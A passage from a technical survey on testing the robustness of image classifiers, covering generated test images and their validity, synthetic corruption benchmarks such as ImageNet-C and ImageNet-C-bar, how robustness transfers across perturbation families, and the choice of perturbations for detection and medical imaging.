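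The correlation of 0.93 exaggerates how well the method compares detectors. Performance fell when the detectors moved to one scanner and rose when they moved to the other, and the generated images reproduced both directions, which alone produces a high correlation. Kendall's τ, which depends only on the order of the results, was 0.49. With two equal groups of nine, a test that predicted every direction correctly but ordered the detectors at random within each group would score about 0.53. For scanners, there is no sign that the generated images can be used to predict which detector will perform best. For recorded sex, τ was 0.70, which suggests the method has some ability to rank detectors.

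On mammograms, the correlation was lower, at 0.69, and the generated images underestimated the damage from one scanner. The hand-written perturbations were also at a disadvantage, because the researchers used each at a single severity, while the generator had seen images from the target scanner. Stammel and colleagues accept that their method needs such images, but argue that the generator needs no diagnoses and that hospitals often have many images from a scanner but few with matched, reliable labels.

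Dünkel and colleagues got a less favourable result when they compared generated weather with real photographs. They trained ResNet-50 to recognise ten kinds of object, and its accuracy was 68.4% on photographs taken in real snow, fog and rain. On generated weather, its accuracy stayed at about 95% up to strength 1.5, and even at the highest strength it was higher than on the real photographs. They attribute the gap to other differences in the real photographs, such as lower image quality, but the generated weather may also be too easy.

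### Invalid edits

The main objection to using generative models for tests is that they often change more than they should. For LANCE, 15 people judged a sample of 50 edited images and found the original label still plausible for 95% of them. The other 5% matter because ResNet-50's accuracy fell by only 5.8 points. If 5% of the images are invalid and ResNet-50 would otherwise have got 80% of them right, they could account for up to 4 of those points. One invalid edit changed a typewriter into a stapler in a picture whose correct label was "space bar".

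The problem gets worse as models improve. Suppose a share v of the test images is invalid, and the model has an error rate e on the valid ones. If the test counts every invalid image as an error, the share of apparent errors that are really faults of the test is

v / (v + (1 − v) × e)

If 5% of generated inputs are invalid and all of them count as errors, they make up 21% of the apparent errors for a model with a 20% error rate on valid inputs, and 51% for a model with a 5% error rate. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) cites an experiment with human judges that also found that generated inputs that caused errors were more likely to be invalid when the system under test was good.

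Searching a generator for images that a classifier gets wrong adds to the risk. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) used a genetic algorithm to search the hidden codes of three kinds of generator. The algorithm repeatedly combines and alters the codes that bring the classifier closest to an error. They had 364 people judge the results. Simple autoencoders were good enough for handwritten digits, but on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, diffusion models produced up to 80% more valid images that kept their label. A better generator therefore reduces the problem, but people still had to check its output.

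Designers mainly use filters to remove invalid images, but a filter can also remove the most useful test images, because it may reject valid images that are hard for the classifier. Dünkel and colleagues measured this on images labelled by people. A filter based only on CLIP's comparison of image and text removed 90% of the invalid images but also 36% of the valid ones, which made ResNet-50 look more robust than it was. Their four-part filter removed 88% of the invalid images and 12% of the valid ones. In a final check of 300 images that had passed, people judged 1% to be invalid.

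*VLTest* (2026) tests models that take images with text. Before running the model under test, it removes image variants that are likely to change the correct answer, so the model's errors can't influence which images are kept.

Newer generators still fail often when the instructions are demanding. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) needed images that showed a particular answer to a question, and used GPT-4o to check them. Of 78,872 images, 16,992 (22%) did not show the answer, and 12,207 had it written on them as text. The paper tested edited models, not robustness, and keeping an existing object recognisable is an easier task. Automatic checks make mistakes too. *DiffSeg30k* (2025), a dataset for detecting edited pictures, discarded about half of its edits using a vision-language model, which sometimes scored the whole image instead of the edited part.

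### Artefacts, cost and the cause of a failure

A model may also fail because of traces the generator leaves in the image. *VIBE* (2026) reports checkerboard patterns on faces and skies, and small shifts or stretches of the whole picture, in images collected to train an image editor. Filtering out the affected images removed about 35% of the data.

The usual check for artefacts from the generator is a control image passed through it with no change requested. Prabhu and colleagues reconstructed their photographs this way, and no model's accuracy changed by more than 0.4 points. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) also asks the editor to change nothing and looks for differences. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) regenerates the unaltered scenes too, so that they share the look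 of the edited ones. These controls take little effort and are worth including in any generated test, but they can't rule out artefacts that appear only when the editor makes a large change.

Cost is now a smaller obstacle. CNS-Bench took about 2,000 GPU-hours to train its 1,400 add-ons and another 350 to generate the images, or around 44 GPU-seconds of generation per image kept. Commercial editors need no such training. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) edits pictures so that the correct answer changes, then uses them for training. It made 4,396 successful edits from 5,079 attempts for about 643 yuan, or 0.15 yuan per successful edit. Each attempt took roughly 12 seconds, which is fast enough to build a fixed dataset but far too slow for tests in a driving simulator. Checking the images is likely to cost more than making them.

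The cause of a failure is harder to identify than in a hand-built test, because a generator that changes one feature tends to change others that often occur with it. When LANCE changed "woman" to "middle-aged woman" in a picture labelled "miniskirt", the editor also altered her clothes. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot always attribute a failure to the intended change. They also suggest that classifiers fail abruptly on cartoons because "comic book" is an ImageNet class. If so, "comic book" is arguably not a wrong answer.

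Several tests try to limit what changes in the image. *SABRE* (2026) uses editing prompts that state what to preserve as well as what to change. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) also checks the result. It outlines the object that should change, then requires enough change inside the outline and very little outside. This works for swapping one dog for another but not for adding fog, which should alter the whole picture. It also cannot separate two changes to the same object, such as a dog's breed and its size. If a generated test suggests that a model relies on the breed of dog to recognise a sled, a few dozen real photographs of sleds with other breeds would be a good way to check.

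## Whether robustness to one family predicts robustness to another

A good score on ImageNet-C means that a model copes with 15 kinds of change to a photograph. Most people who use such a score also want to know whether the model will cope with changes that nobody tested. The main experiments on this question date from 2019 to 2021 and mostly used models trained on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. Their measurements are out of date, but they explain how a score on one family can mislead, and researchers in 2025 and 2026 have checked some of the findings on models trained on much larger datasets.

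### Why training on noise can hurt in fog

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained classifiers on noisy photographs and tested them on other corruptions. These are their results for ResNet-50 on clean ImageNet and on 12 of the ImageNet-C corruptions. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast operations from AutoAugment because the test corruptions include both.

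| Test images | Ordinary training | Training on Gaussian noise | Training with AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 74.3% | 77.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% | 58.0% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% | 65.3% |
| Contrast | 44.5% | 35.8% | 56.6% |
| Average of 12 corruptions | 50.9% | 57.4% | 58.8% |

Training on noise raised the average by 6.5 points, but the average alone doesn't show the losses of about 10 points in fog and 9 under changed contrast.

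Yin and colleagues explain these losses by frequency. An image can be broken down into wave patterns, with low frequencies carrying gradual changes, such as a bright sky above a dark field, and high frequencies carrying fine detail, such as fur. Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies, while Gaussian noise has the same amount in all of them. The noise therefore hides the fine detail but leaves the broad shapes mostly intact, so a model trained on noisy images learns to rely on those shapes. Fog and changes in contrast alter mainly the low frequencies, which that model depends on.

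For a corruption c and an image x, the share of the change that lies in the high frequencies is

‖H(c(x) − x)‖² / ‖c(x) − x‖²

where H removes everything except the high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, training on noise helped most with corruptions that had a large share and tended to hurt with those that had a small one. The researchers also added noise of a fixed total strength to selected frequencies only. When they put it all in the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the one trained on noise. In the high frequencies, the network trained on noise did far better.

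Frequency does not explain everything, though. The researchers made a "fog noise" with the same average strength as fog at every frequency, and trained a network on it. This should have helped in fog if frequency were all that mattered, but accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry too much of the information in photographs.

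### Measuring how similar two perturbations are

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, compared perturbations by their effect on a network's internal signals. Let h(x) be the list of numbers in the last hidden layer of a network that had only the usual training. A perturbation t then has the features

f(t) = average over images x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)]

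and two perturbations are similar if their features are close together. To compare a whole training family with a corruption, the researchers drew a sample A of 100,000 perturbations from the family and took the distance to the nearest one:

distance = min over a in A of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖

where the average covers 100 random versions of the corruption c.

They measure distance to the nearest perturbation rather than to the family's average because a network needs only a few relevant examples to learn to handle a corruption. Suppose a corruption has the features (4, 0) and a training family contains two perturbations, at (4, 1) and (−4, 1). The family's average is (0, 1), more than 4 away from the corruption, but its nearest member is only 1 away. In one experiment, they trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, and errors on impulse noise stayed low until almost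 none of the training images contained it.

They then trained a CIFAR-10 network with each of the 512 subsets of nine operations, five geometric and four that change colours, and tested it on the 15 standard corruptions. Networks tended to make fewer errors on a corruption when their training family was closer to it. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions and reached 0.90 for impulse noise. It was weak for brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35).

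Larger subsets are likely to come closer to any given corruption, so part of this correlation could reflect variety rather than similarity. A further experiment makes it less likely that variety explains all of it. The researchers took perturbations from AugMix, a training method that blends several altered copies of an image, and sorted them by distance to the test corruptions. A network trained on about 100 of the nearest did slightly better than one trained on the full range, while training on the most distant ones lowered accuracy by about 5 points.

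The measure also reveals unplanned overlaps between training and testing. For example, overlaying copies of an image shifted sideways produces something like motion blur. A researcher can follow ImageNet-C's rule against training on the test perturbations and still train on very similar ones.

### ImageNet-C-bar

To see how much those relatives had helped, Mintun and colleagues built a second test, ImageNet-C-bar, from corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C:

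1. They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online, keeping the pictures recognisable at every severity.
2. They assembled 100,000 candidate sets of ten corruptions. In each set, an ordinary network's average error was within one point of its error on ImageNet-C.
3. They measured how far each corruption in a set was from the nearest one in ImageNet-C.
4. They kept the ten corruptions that added most to the distance, including a checkerboard, sine waves and the ripples of light seen under water.

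They settled on this procedure before looking at how any training method performed. The table gives ResNet-50's error on both tests and how many points each method improved on ordinary training.

| Training method | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-C-bar | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
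| Stylized-ImageNet (repaints photographs in artistic styles) | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian (adds noise to a square patch) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT (adds noise tuned to cause errors) | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment (uses image-processing networks with scrambled internals) | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

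Every method lost part of its advantage on the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian and AugMix performed equally well on ImageNet-C, but AugMix kept more than half of its gain on the new corruptions, while Patch Gaussian kept an eighth. Varied perturbations generally transferred better than noise alone. Patch Gaussian did better on the CIFAR-10 version of the test, with an error of 23.8% compared with 27.1% for ordinary training.

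The remaining gains were also uneven, coming almost entirely from two of the ten corruptions, the checkerboard and a kind of speckled noise. Without these two, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training. The speckled noise looks rather like impulse noise, and Mintun and colleagues suspect that its measured distance from ImageNet-C is too large.

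Five other models that do not owe their robustness mainly to augmentation served as a check. Their errors changed by between −3.4 and +1.1 points from ImageNet-C to the new test, so the new test is not harder in general.

### Synthetic corruptions and real photographs

Both of these tests alter existing photographs by computer. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 trained models under 213 conditions to find out whether robustness to such synthetic changes predicts robustness to natural shifts, which are new, unmodified photographs that differ from the training data. The natural shifts included ImageNetV2, collected by repeating the process that produced ImageNet's test photographs, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual settings.

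More accurate models usually do better on new photographs as well, so Taori and colleagues separate robustness from accuracy. Let acc₁ be a model's accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ its accuracy on the new photographs. They fitted a curve β to 78 ordinary models, which gives the acc₂ to expect from a given acc₁. A model's effective robustness is

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Suppose ordinary models that score 75% on the standard test typically score 63% on the new photographs, and those that score 80% typically score 69%. A model that scores 75% and 65% has an effective robustness of +2 points. One that scores 80% and 67% has an effective robustness of −2 points, although it is more accurate on both tests.

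Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated only weakly with effective robustness to image corruptions (0.24) and hardly at all with effective robustness to adversarial perturbations (−0.05). Robustness to some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted robustness to natural shifts better than average robustness across corruptions did. However, training on those corruptions did not make models noticeably more robust to natural shifts.

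Some models trained on far more data were exceptions, with positive effective robustness on new photographs, but the gains were only about 1 to 2 points, and one model trained on 300 million images had none. Adversarially trained models also had an average effective robustness of 5 to 7 points on neighbouring frames of a video, but the training lowered their accuracy. On one of the two video tests, those based on ResNet-50 scored 8.5 points lower than the ordinary version.

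DeepAugment with AugMix was an exception on a third kind of shift, with an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, a collection of 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) created ImageNet-R and DeepAugment in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, and drew a more favourable conclusion about synthetic tests. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered ResNet-50's error on the renditions from 63.9% to 53.2% and left its error on ordinary photographs of the same classes almost unchanged. They also collected 1,000 blurry photographs from the web, and everything that helped on ImageNet-C helped on these too.

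Two of their other tests came out differently. In the first, they trained networks to recognise types of business from North American storefronts. The ordinary network's error rose from 27.2% on similar images to 56.7% on storefronts in France. AugMix lowered the French figure only to 55.4%, and the three other augmentations raised it. In the second, which used photographs of clothes with changes in size, viewpoint and zoom, the methods helped little beyond their effect on ordinary accuracy.

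These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. ImageNet-C contains synthetic blur, so it should track real blur, but there is no reason for blur or noise to prepare a model for French architecture. Mintun and colleagues likewise propose that synthetic results should carry over to real changes that look similar and usually not to others, though they did not test this on real photographs. This explanation fits the evidence better than a general claim that synthetic tests do or do not work.

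### Does the pattern hold for newer models?

Models trained on web images have probably seen corruptions like those in ImageNet-C, so Li and colleagues tested 58 models on LAION-C, their set of six stranger perturbations. The models' scores had levelled off on ImageNet-C but still differed widely on LAION-C. Familiarity with the corruptions can't explain all the progress, however, because the best models matched or beat the best of 19 people on perturbations the models had probably never seen.

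Newer models can also have specific weaknesses. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025), CLIP models were less robust to Gaussian noise than networks of almost the same design trained on labelled images, mainly because of the constants used to rescale input pixel values. Replacing these constants made the CLIP models more robust. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared CLIP models that differed only in their training data, and found that certain masks laid over the image reversed the ranking of two of them.

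Some advantages seem to hold across perturbations. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far nine perturbations moved the internal representations of six CLIP and DINOv2 models. In two pairs of similarly sized CLIP models, the vision transformer was more stable than the convolutional network under all nine perturbations and on all three datasets. None of the six models was robust in general, and frosted-glass blur cut one ImageNet classifier's accuracy by 9.4%.

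The best recent evidence on real changes comes from Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*. They used photographs that other researchers had displayed on a screen or printed, then photographed again under many camera and lighting settings. For each of 44 classifiers, they took the images it classified correctly and ranked them by its average confidence in the right answer under 18 synthetic corruptions. If a tester can afford to rephotograph only 20% of the images, choosing those with the lowest confidence finds this share of the real failures under mild conditions:

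| How the tester chooses images | Screen | Print |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence under synthetic corruptions | 67% | 45% |
| Confidence under geometric and brightness changes | 60% | 37% |
| Confidence on the clean image | 58% | 36% |

Synthetic corruptions were therefore useful for deciding which images to test in the real world, but they were hardly better than guessing at identifying failures in the most extreme print conditions. They also gave mixed results in predicting how well a model would do overall, which is what benchmark scores are usually for.

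Results look more encouraging for models that label every pixel in a street scene. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) found a strong correlation between average performance on synthetic corruptions and performance on real ones. Simulated snow matched well, but simulated fog and brightness did not. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same pattern and concludes that researchers no longer need to collect photographs of real conditions. That conclusion is too strong, because the correlation is between raw scores and may only reflect that better models do better on everything. Effective robustness was meant to solve this problem.

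### Held-back and redrawn perturbations

Mintun and colleagues compare the perturbations used in training to a training set and those in the benchmark to a test set. By that standard both sets are tiny, since ImageNet-C has only 15 test corruptions. They recommend tuning a method on one set of corruptions and testing it on a dissimilar set.

A second public test set helps only for a while, because researchers now report results on both sets, as in *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), and developers can tune their methods to both. When Li and colleagues trained a large model further on their six perturbations, its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on images covered with stickers. This showed that the images still contained enough information to answer the questions. Li and colleagues ask others not to train on the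 set, but nobody can enforce this.

An organiser can keep the perturbations secret and run the submitted models privately. Outsiders then can't check whether the perturbations preserve the label, and developers can still learn about them from the scores if they submit often enough. Alternatively, the organiser can draw new kinds of perturbation for each round. Changing only the random numbers, so that each image gets a fresh pattern of the same noise, does little to prevent fitting to the perturbations, because a model trained on that noise will be robust to any pattern of it.

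Scores from different rounds are then hard to compare, even if the rounds are equally difficult for one reference model. Mintun and colleagues matched ImageNet-C-bar to ImageNet-C in this way, and a vision transformer's error was still 3.4 points lower on ImageNet-C-bar. A model that gains three points from one round to the next may therefore not have improved. Running several older models again in every round would show how much the difficulty has changed, but it would take extra computation and require keeping those models available.

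Small technical differences also matter. Mintun and colleagues applied corruptions in memory instead of loading compressed image files, and warn that this can affect results, especially for high-frequency corruptions. Wei and colleagues did not keep the random seeds for their synthetic images, so others can repeat the procedure but may not get exactly the same images. An organiser who redraws perturbations should save the seeds and code, and publish them after the round ends.

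## Which photograph perturbations work for other image tasks

A perturbation that suits one image task can fail for another because the correct answers depend on different properties of the image. Most of the evidence comes from training with perturbed images, so it shows what information a task needs but not how robust a trained model is.

### Reusing a searched family on other photographs

Perturbations chosen for one collection of photographs often help on another. Cubuk and colleagues used AutoAugment, their reinforcement-learning search, to find a perturbation policy for ImageNet, then used that policy to train networks on five smaller datasets without searching again. They trained these networks from scratch, so the benefit came from the perturbations and not from features learned on ImageNet.

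| Dataset | Training images | Error, ordinary augmentation | Error, ImageNet policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 2,040 | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 3,060 | 19.4% | 13.1% |
| Pets | 3,680 | 13.5% | 11.0% |
| Aircraft | 6,667 | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Cars | 8,144 | 6.4% | 5.2% |

The policy, mostly colour changes with some rotation, removed 19% to 32% of the errors. The comparison did not include a random policy, so it doesn't show that the search was necessary.

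House numbers needed different operations. The search inverted their colours. It also often sheared and rotated them, probably because people often photograph house numbers at an angle. It rarely sheared the everyday objects in CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 policy helped a little on house numbers, but less than the policy found for them.

Cutout, which blanks out a square, transferred badly to photographs of house numbers when training data was scarce. With 1,000 training images, it raised a wide network's error from 13.2% to 32.5%. But it lowered the same network's error from 18.8% to 16.5% when trained on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images, so a shortage of images can't be the whole reason. The blank square may hide too much of a digit. If so, Cutout would also be a doubtful robustness test for digits, since an 8 with its left side missing looks like a 3.

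### Tasks that need what a perturbation removes

In contrastive learning, the perturbations teach a model what to ignore, which makes it easier to see what each task needs. Ericsson and Gouk (2021), in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, trained three networks on ImageNet without labels. The first saw only spatial changes (crops and horizontal flips), the second only changes of appearance (colour changes, greyscale and blur), and the third all five, which is the usual choice. They then froze each network and trained a simple model on its internal representations for six tasks:

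| Task | Measure | Spatial | Appearance | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 92% | 84% | 96% |
| Caltech-101 | Accuracy | 65% | 57% | 87% |
| Flowers | Accuracy | 74% | 20% | 83% |
| Facial landmarks, 300W | R² | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Facial landmarks, CelebA | R² | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Body pose, Leeds Sports Pose | R² | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Locating the corner of an eye depends on exact position, which crops and flips train a network to ignore. On 300W, the network trained without crops and flips did much better than the one trained on all five changes. The usual set of changes still did best on body pose, though, so leaving out crops and flips doesn't help with every task that involves position.

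The 20% on flowers is no better than the 21% from an untrained network. The lack of crops is a likelier cause than the loss of colour, because the network trained on all five operations saw the same colour changes and reached 83%. Without crops, the second network could probably match copies by their layout without learning much about objects.

Ericsson and Gouk also tested how stable the representations were under real changes, on a scale where 1 means the representation did not change. When photographs showed an object from different angles, the spatial network scored 0.84 and the appearance network 0.54. For real blur, the scores were 0.82 and 0.98. Training on artificial changes therefore carried over to real changes of the same broad kind, except for lighting. When a spotlight moved around an object, the spatial network scored 0.90 and the one trained on colour changes scored 0.79.

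Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, measured the effect of adding a single operation, rotation by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. On photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, a contrastive model's accuracy at identifying an image's rotation fell from 61.1% to 43.3%. This drop is expected because rotation changes the correct answer to the task. Accuracy at naming the object also fell, from 81.0% to 79.4%. Orientation is a useful clue to an object's identity because objects such as cars rarely appear upside down.

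They then built a model with several sets of representations, each sensitive to one perturbation and trained to ignore the others. They compared it with an ordinary contrastive model in two robustness tests, on 13 classes from ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings, and on 100 classes from ImageNet-C:

| Training | ObjectNet | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contrastive model | 29.2% | 48.2% |
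| New model, with rotation | 34.2% | 42.7% |
| New model, with random textures | 30.1% | 51.3% |

Rotation helped with unusual viewpoints but hurt under corruption, while random textures helped mainly under corruption. The new design may explain part of the difference from the ordinary model, but not the difference between the last two rows.

Colour mattered more for identifying species. When Xiao and colleagues added the colour-sensitive representations to those trained to ignore every change, a classifier's accuracy on 1,010 species rose from 38.5% to 42.9%.

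In *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) found that stronger colour changes in training left less colour information in a network's representations and lowered its accuracy on flowers and food. To counter this, they made the network also predict how differently the two copies of each image had been cropped and recoloured, so that it could not discard this information entirely. For a small network, this raised accuracy on flowers from 59.2% to 72.2% and on food from 34.0% to 41.6%.

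A test of flower recognition can still fairly include mild colour shifts, because a flower in evening light is the same species. Turning a yellow flower blue may be unfair, and a greyscale picture may leave no way to tell two species apart.

### Object detection

An object detector draws a box around each object and names it. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues showed in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) that ImageNet-C can be reused for this task with few changes. They kept its corruptions, severity levels and rule against training on the corruptions, and adapted the code to images of any size.

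Noise, fog or a change of brightness leaves every object where it was, so the original bounding boxes still apply. Elastic distortion moves parts of the image, so the original boxes may no longer fit. Suppose an object 100 pixels wide moves 10 pixels sideways and the detector's box fits its new position exactly. The overlap between the detector's box and the old one, divided by their combined area, is 90/110, or 82%. That counts as correct under the 50% threshold used for the PASCAL VOC dataset. COCO and Cityscapes average over thresholds up to 95%, so the detector would lose points for a correct answer unless the tester moved the original box too.

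Michaelis and colleagues measured average precision, which rewards a detector for finding objects and penalises false detections. If P is the score on clean images and P(c, s) the score under corruption c at severity s, then

relative performance = (average of P(c, s) over all corruptions and severities) / P

The results for Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, built on ResNet-50 were:

| Dataset | Clean | Corrupted | Relative performance |
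|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% |
| COCO | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |

PASCAL VOC's lenient threshold makes its figures hard to compare with the others. COCO and Cityscapes use the same measure, and the detector started at almost the same score on both but lost much more on Cityscapes. The researchers point to the many small objects in street scenes as a reason. A blur a few pixels wide hardly affects a car that fills the picture but can erase a distant pedestrian. Severities chosen for ImageNet, where the object is usually large, therefore need rechecking for detection.

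How much a corruption changes an image's pixels is a poor guide to how much it hurts performance. Fog and brightness changed the images a lot but hurt performance relatively little, while impulse noise altered few pixels and hurt it a lot. Across the corruptions on PASCAL VOC, larger pixel changes went with slightly better performance (a correlation of 0.45).

Training on images repainted in artistic styles, a method from classification, also worked for detection. Adding repainted copies to the training images raised the score on corrupted images from 18.2 to 20.4 on COCO and from 12.2 to 17.2 on Cityscapes. The score on clean images fell by 1.7 points on COCO and hardly at all on Cityscapes. Replacing the original images with repainted copies lowered the clean COCO score from 36.3 to 21.5.

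Michaelis and colleagues conclude that performance on their benchmark predicts performance under natural changes, because training on the repainted copies helped in both settings. But the gains on real photographs were small. A detector trained on daytime driving scenes scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night, and adding the copies raised the night score to 22.5. In snow, the score rose from 23.6 to 24.2. It rose much more in thick simulated fog, from 18.7 to 26.2. Also, one training method that helps in both settings is weak evidence that the benchmark would rank different detectors correctly.

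### Medical images

Medical images are a harder case because the sign of disease can be tiny. Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Better Contrastive View from Radiologist's Gaze*, compare a photograph in which a dog fills 35.5% of the picture with a knee X-ray in which the abnormality fills 4.1%. A crop that leaves part of the dog visible can remove the whole abnormality.

One study trained networks without labels on 5,778 knee X-rays, then froze them and trained a simple classifier to grade arthritis from 0 to 4. The best crops zoomed in by 1.0 to 1.2 times, compared with the usual 2 times for photographs, and accuracy began to fall at 1.4 times. The best blanked squares were 16 to 48 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide. Squares wider than 64 pixels (8% of the image's area) hurt performance, while networks for photographs can tolerate squares covering up to a third of the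 picture.

After further training on all the labels, accuracy was 67.3% with these weaker settings and 65.7% with the photograph settings. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers report the best result each network reached on the test images.

They also tried rejecting bad copies instead of weakening the perturbations. They recorded radiologists' eye movements as they read X-rays, trained a network on 354 of these recordings to predict where a radiologist would look, and discarded copies that were missing too much of that area. With all the labels, this did about as well as the weaker settings (67.1%), and with a tenth of the labels it did better (60.5% compared with 58.5%). The same filter could be useful in a robustness test, where a crop is fair only if the abnormality is still visible.

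Cropping was the most useful of the seven operations that van der Sluijs, Bhaskhar and colleagues (2023) tested on chest X-rays in *Exploring Image Augmentations for Siamese Representation Learning with Chest X-Rays*. They applied the operations alone and in pairs when training on the MIMIC-CXR collection. They measured the chance that a model rates a random image with a given condition above a random image without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The best pair, cropping with changes of brightness and contrast, scored 0.760, compared with 0.668 for no perturbation. RandAugment, which chooses operations at random, also scored 0.76. Pairs that included cropping scored 0.023 to 0.092 higher than the others.

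The knee and chest results conflict less than they seem to. A 1.2× zoom keeps 69% of an image's area, and a 2× zoom keeps 25%. When van der Sluijs and colleagues altered both copies of an X-ray, as in the knee study, the best crops kept 30% to 90%. Harsher crops, which kept 20% to 50%, worked best only when they cropped just one copy. Some chest conditions, such as an enlarged heart, also take up much of the image, so they are harder to crop out.

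Colour is the main difficulty in tissue samples, because pathologists stain tissue to make its structures visible. In *Efficient Self-Supervised Barlow Twins from Limited Tissue Slide Cohorts for Colonic Pathology*, Notton, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained networks on colon samples from one hospital to produce matching representations of two altered copies of an image. They began with the usual photograph perturbations and removed them one at a time. Accuracy rose when they removed greyscale, blur, strong colour changes or solarization (which inverts bright pixels), and fell when they removed horizontal flips. Greyscale and colour changes alter the stain, and blur hides the borders of cells. Flips are harmless because tissue has no right way up. They therefore built a new set with weak colour changes, more flips, and rotations and shifts.

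The new set did better in only some tests. On the hospital's own samples, it helped with image patches 800 or 1,400 micrometres wide but not with smaller ones, even though the researchers had chosen it using 410-micrometre patches. On MHIST, another collection of colon polyp images, its accuracy was 75% to 76%, compared with about 82.5% for the photograph set.

Notton and colleagues suggest that the weak colour changes left the network unprepared for MHIST's different stain. That can't be the full explanation, because both sets reached 98% to 99% on a third colon dataset with the same stain as MHIST. Laboratories do stain tissue differently, though, so a moderate shift in stain colour is a realistic test, unlike removing the colour completely.

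Idris, Mohammed and Fanijo (2025), in *Stronger is not better*, compared two sets of perturbations for outlining polyps in Kvasir-SEG, a collection of 1,000 images. One was the strong set from SimCLR, a contrastive method for photographs, with crops, colour distortion and blur. The other had only resizing, rotation and horizontal flips. The table gives the overlap scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Starting point and batch size | Strong set | Basic set |
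|---|---|---|
| Random, 8 | 0.693 | 0.726 |
| Random, 16 | 0.731 | 0.757 |
| Random, 32 | 0.756 | 0.776 |
| Trained on ImageNet, 64 | 0.819 | 0.820 |

The basic set did better when the network started from random weights, but its advantage almost disappeared when the network was pretrained on ImageNet and trained with larger batches. Idris and colleagues replaced the whole set at once, so the results don't show whether the crops, the colour changes or the blur did the harm. The test also used only 200 images.

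### Corruptions chosen for each kind of medical image

Two benchmarks test finished medical models on corrupted images. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024), in *MedMNIST-C*, chose corruptions separately for 12 datasets, based on published accounts of what goes wrong when people record or process each kind of image. All the datasets get JPEG compression and pixelation. These are some of the other choices:

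| Images | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Tissue and blood cells | Stain deposits, air bubbles, two kinds of blur, brightness, contrast, saturation |
| Chest X-rays and abdominal CT scans | Four kinds of noise, Gaussian blur, brightness, contrast, gamma correction (an uneven change of brightness) |
| Skin | Four kinds of noise, three kinds of blur, brightness, contrast, dark corners, printed characters |
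| Breast ultrasound | Speckle noise, motion blur, brightness, lower contrast |

The corruptions have five severities, set separately for each dataset. The researchers don't report having doctors diagnose the corrupted images again, so some severities may hide the diagnosis.

The networks ranked differently than on ImageNet-C. ResNet-50's average accuracy, with every class counted equally, fell from 75.4% on clean images to 56.2% on corrupted ones. AlexNet does far worse than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, but here it did better on both clean and corrupted images, with 78.7% and 62.9%. A vision transformer was the most robust, falling only from 78.9% to 72.0%. Di Salvo and colleagues suggest that the different order may be due to small training sets, some of which have fewer than 1,100 images. A network's score on corrupted photographs is therefore a poor reason to choose it for medical images.

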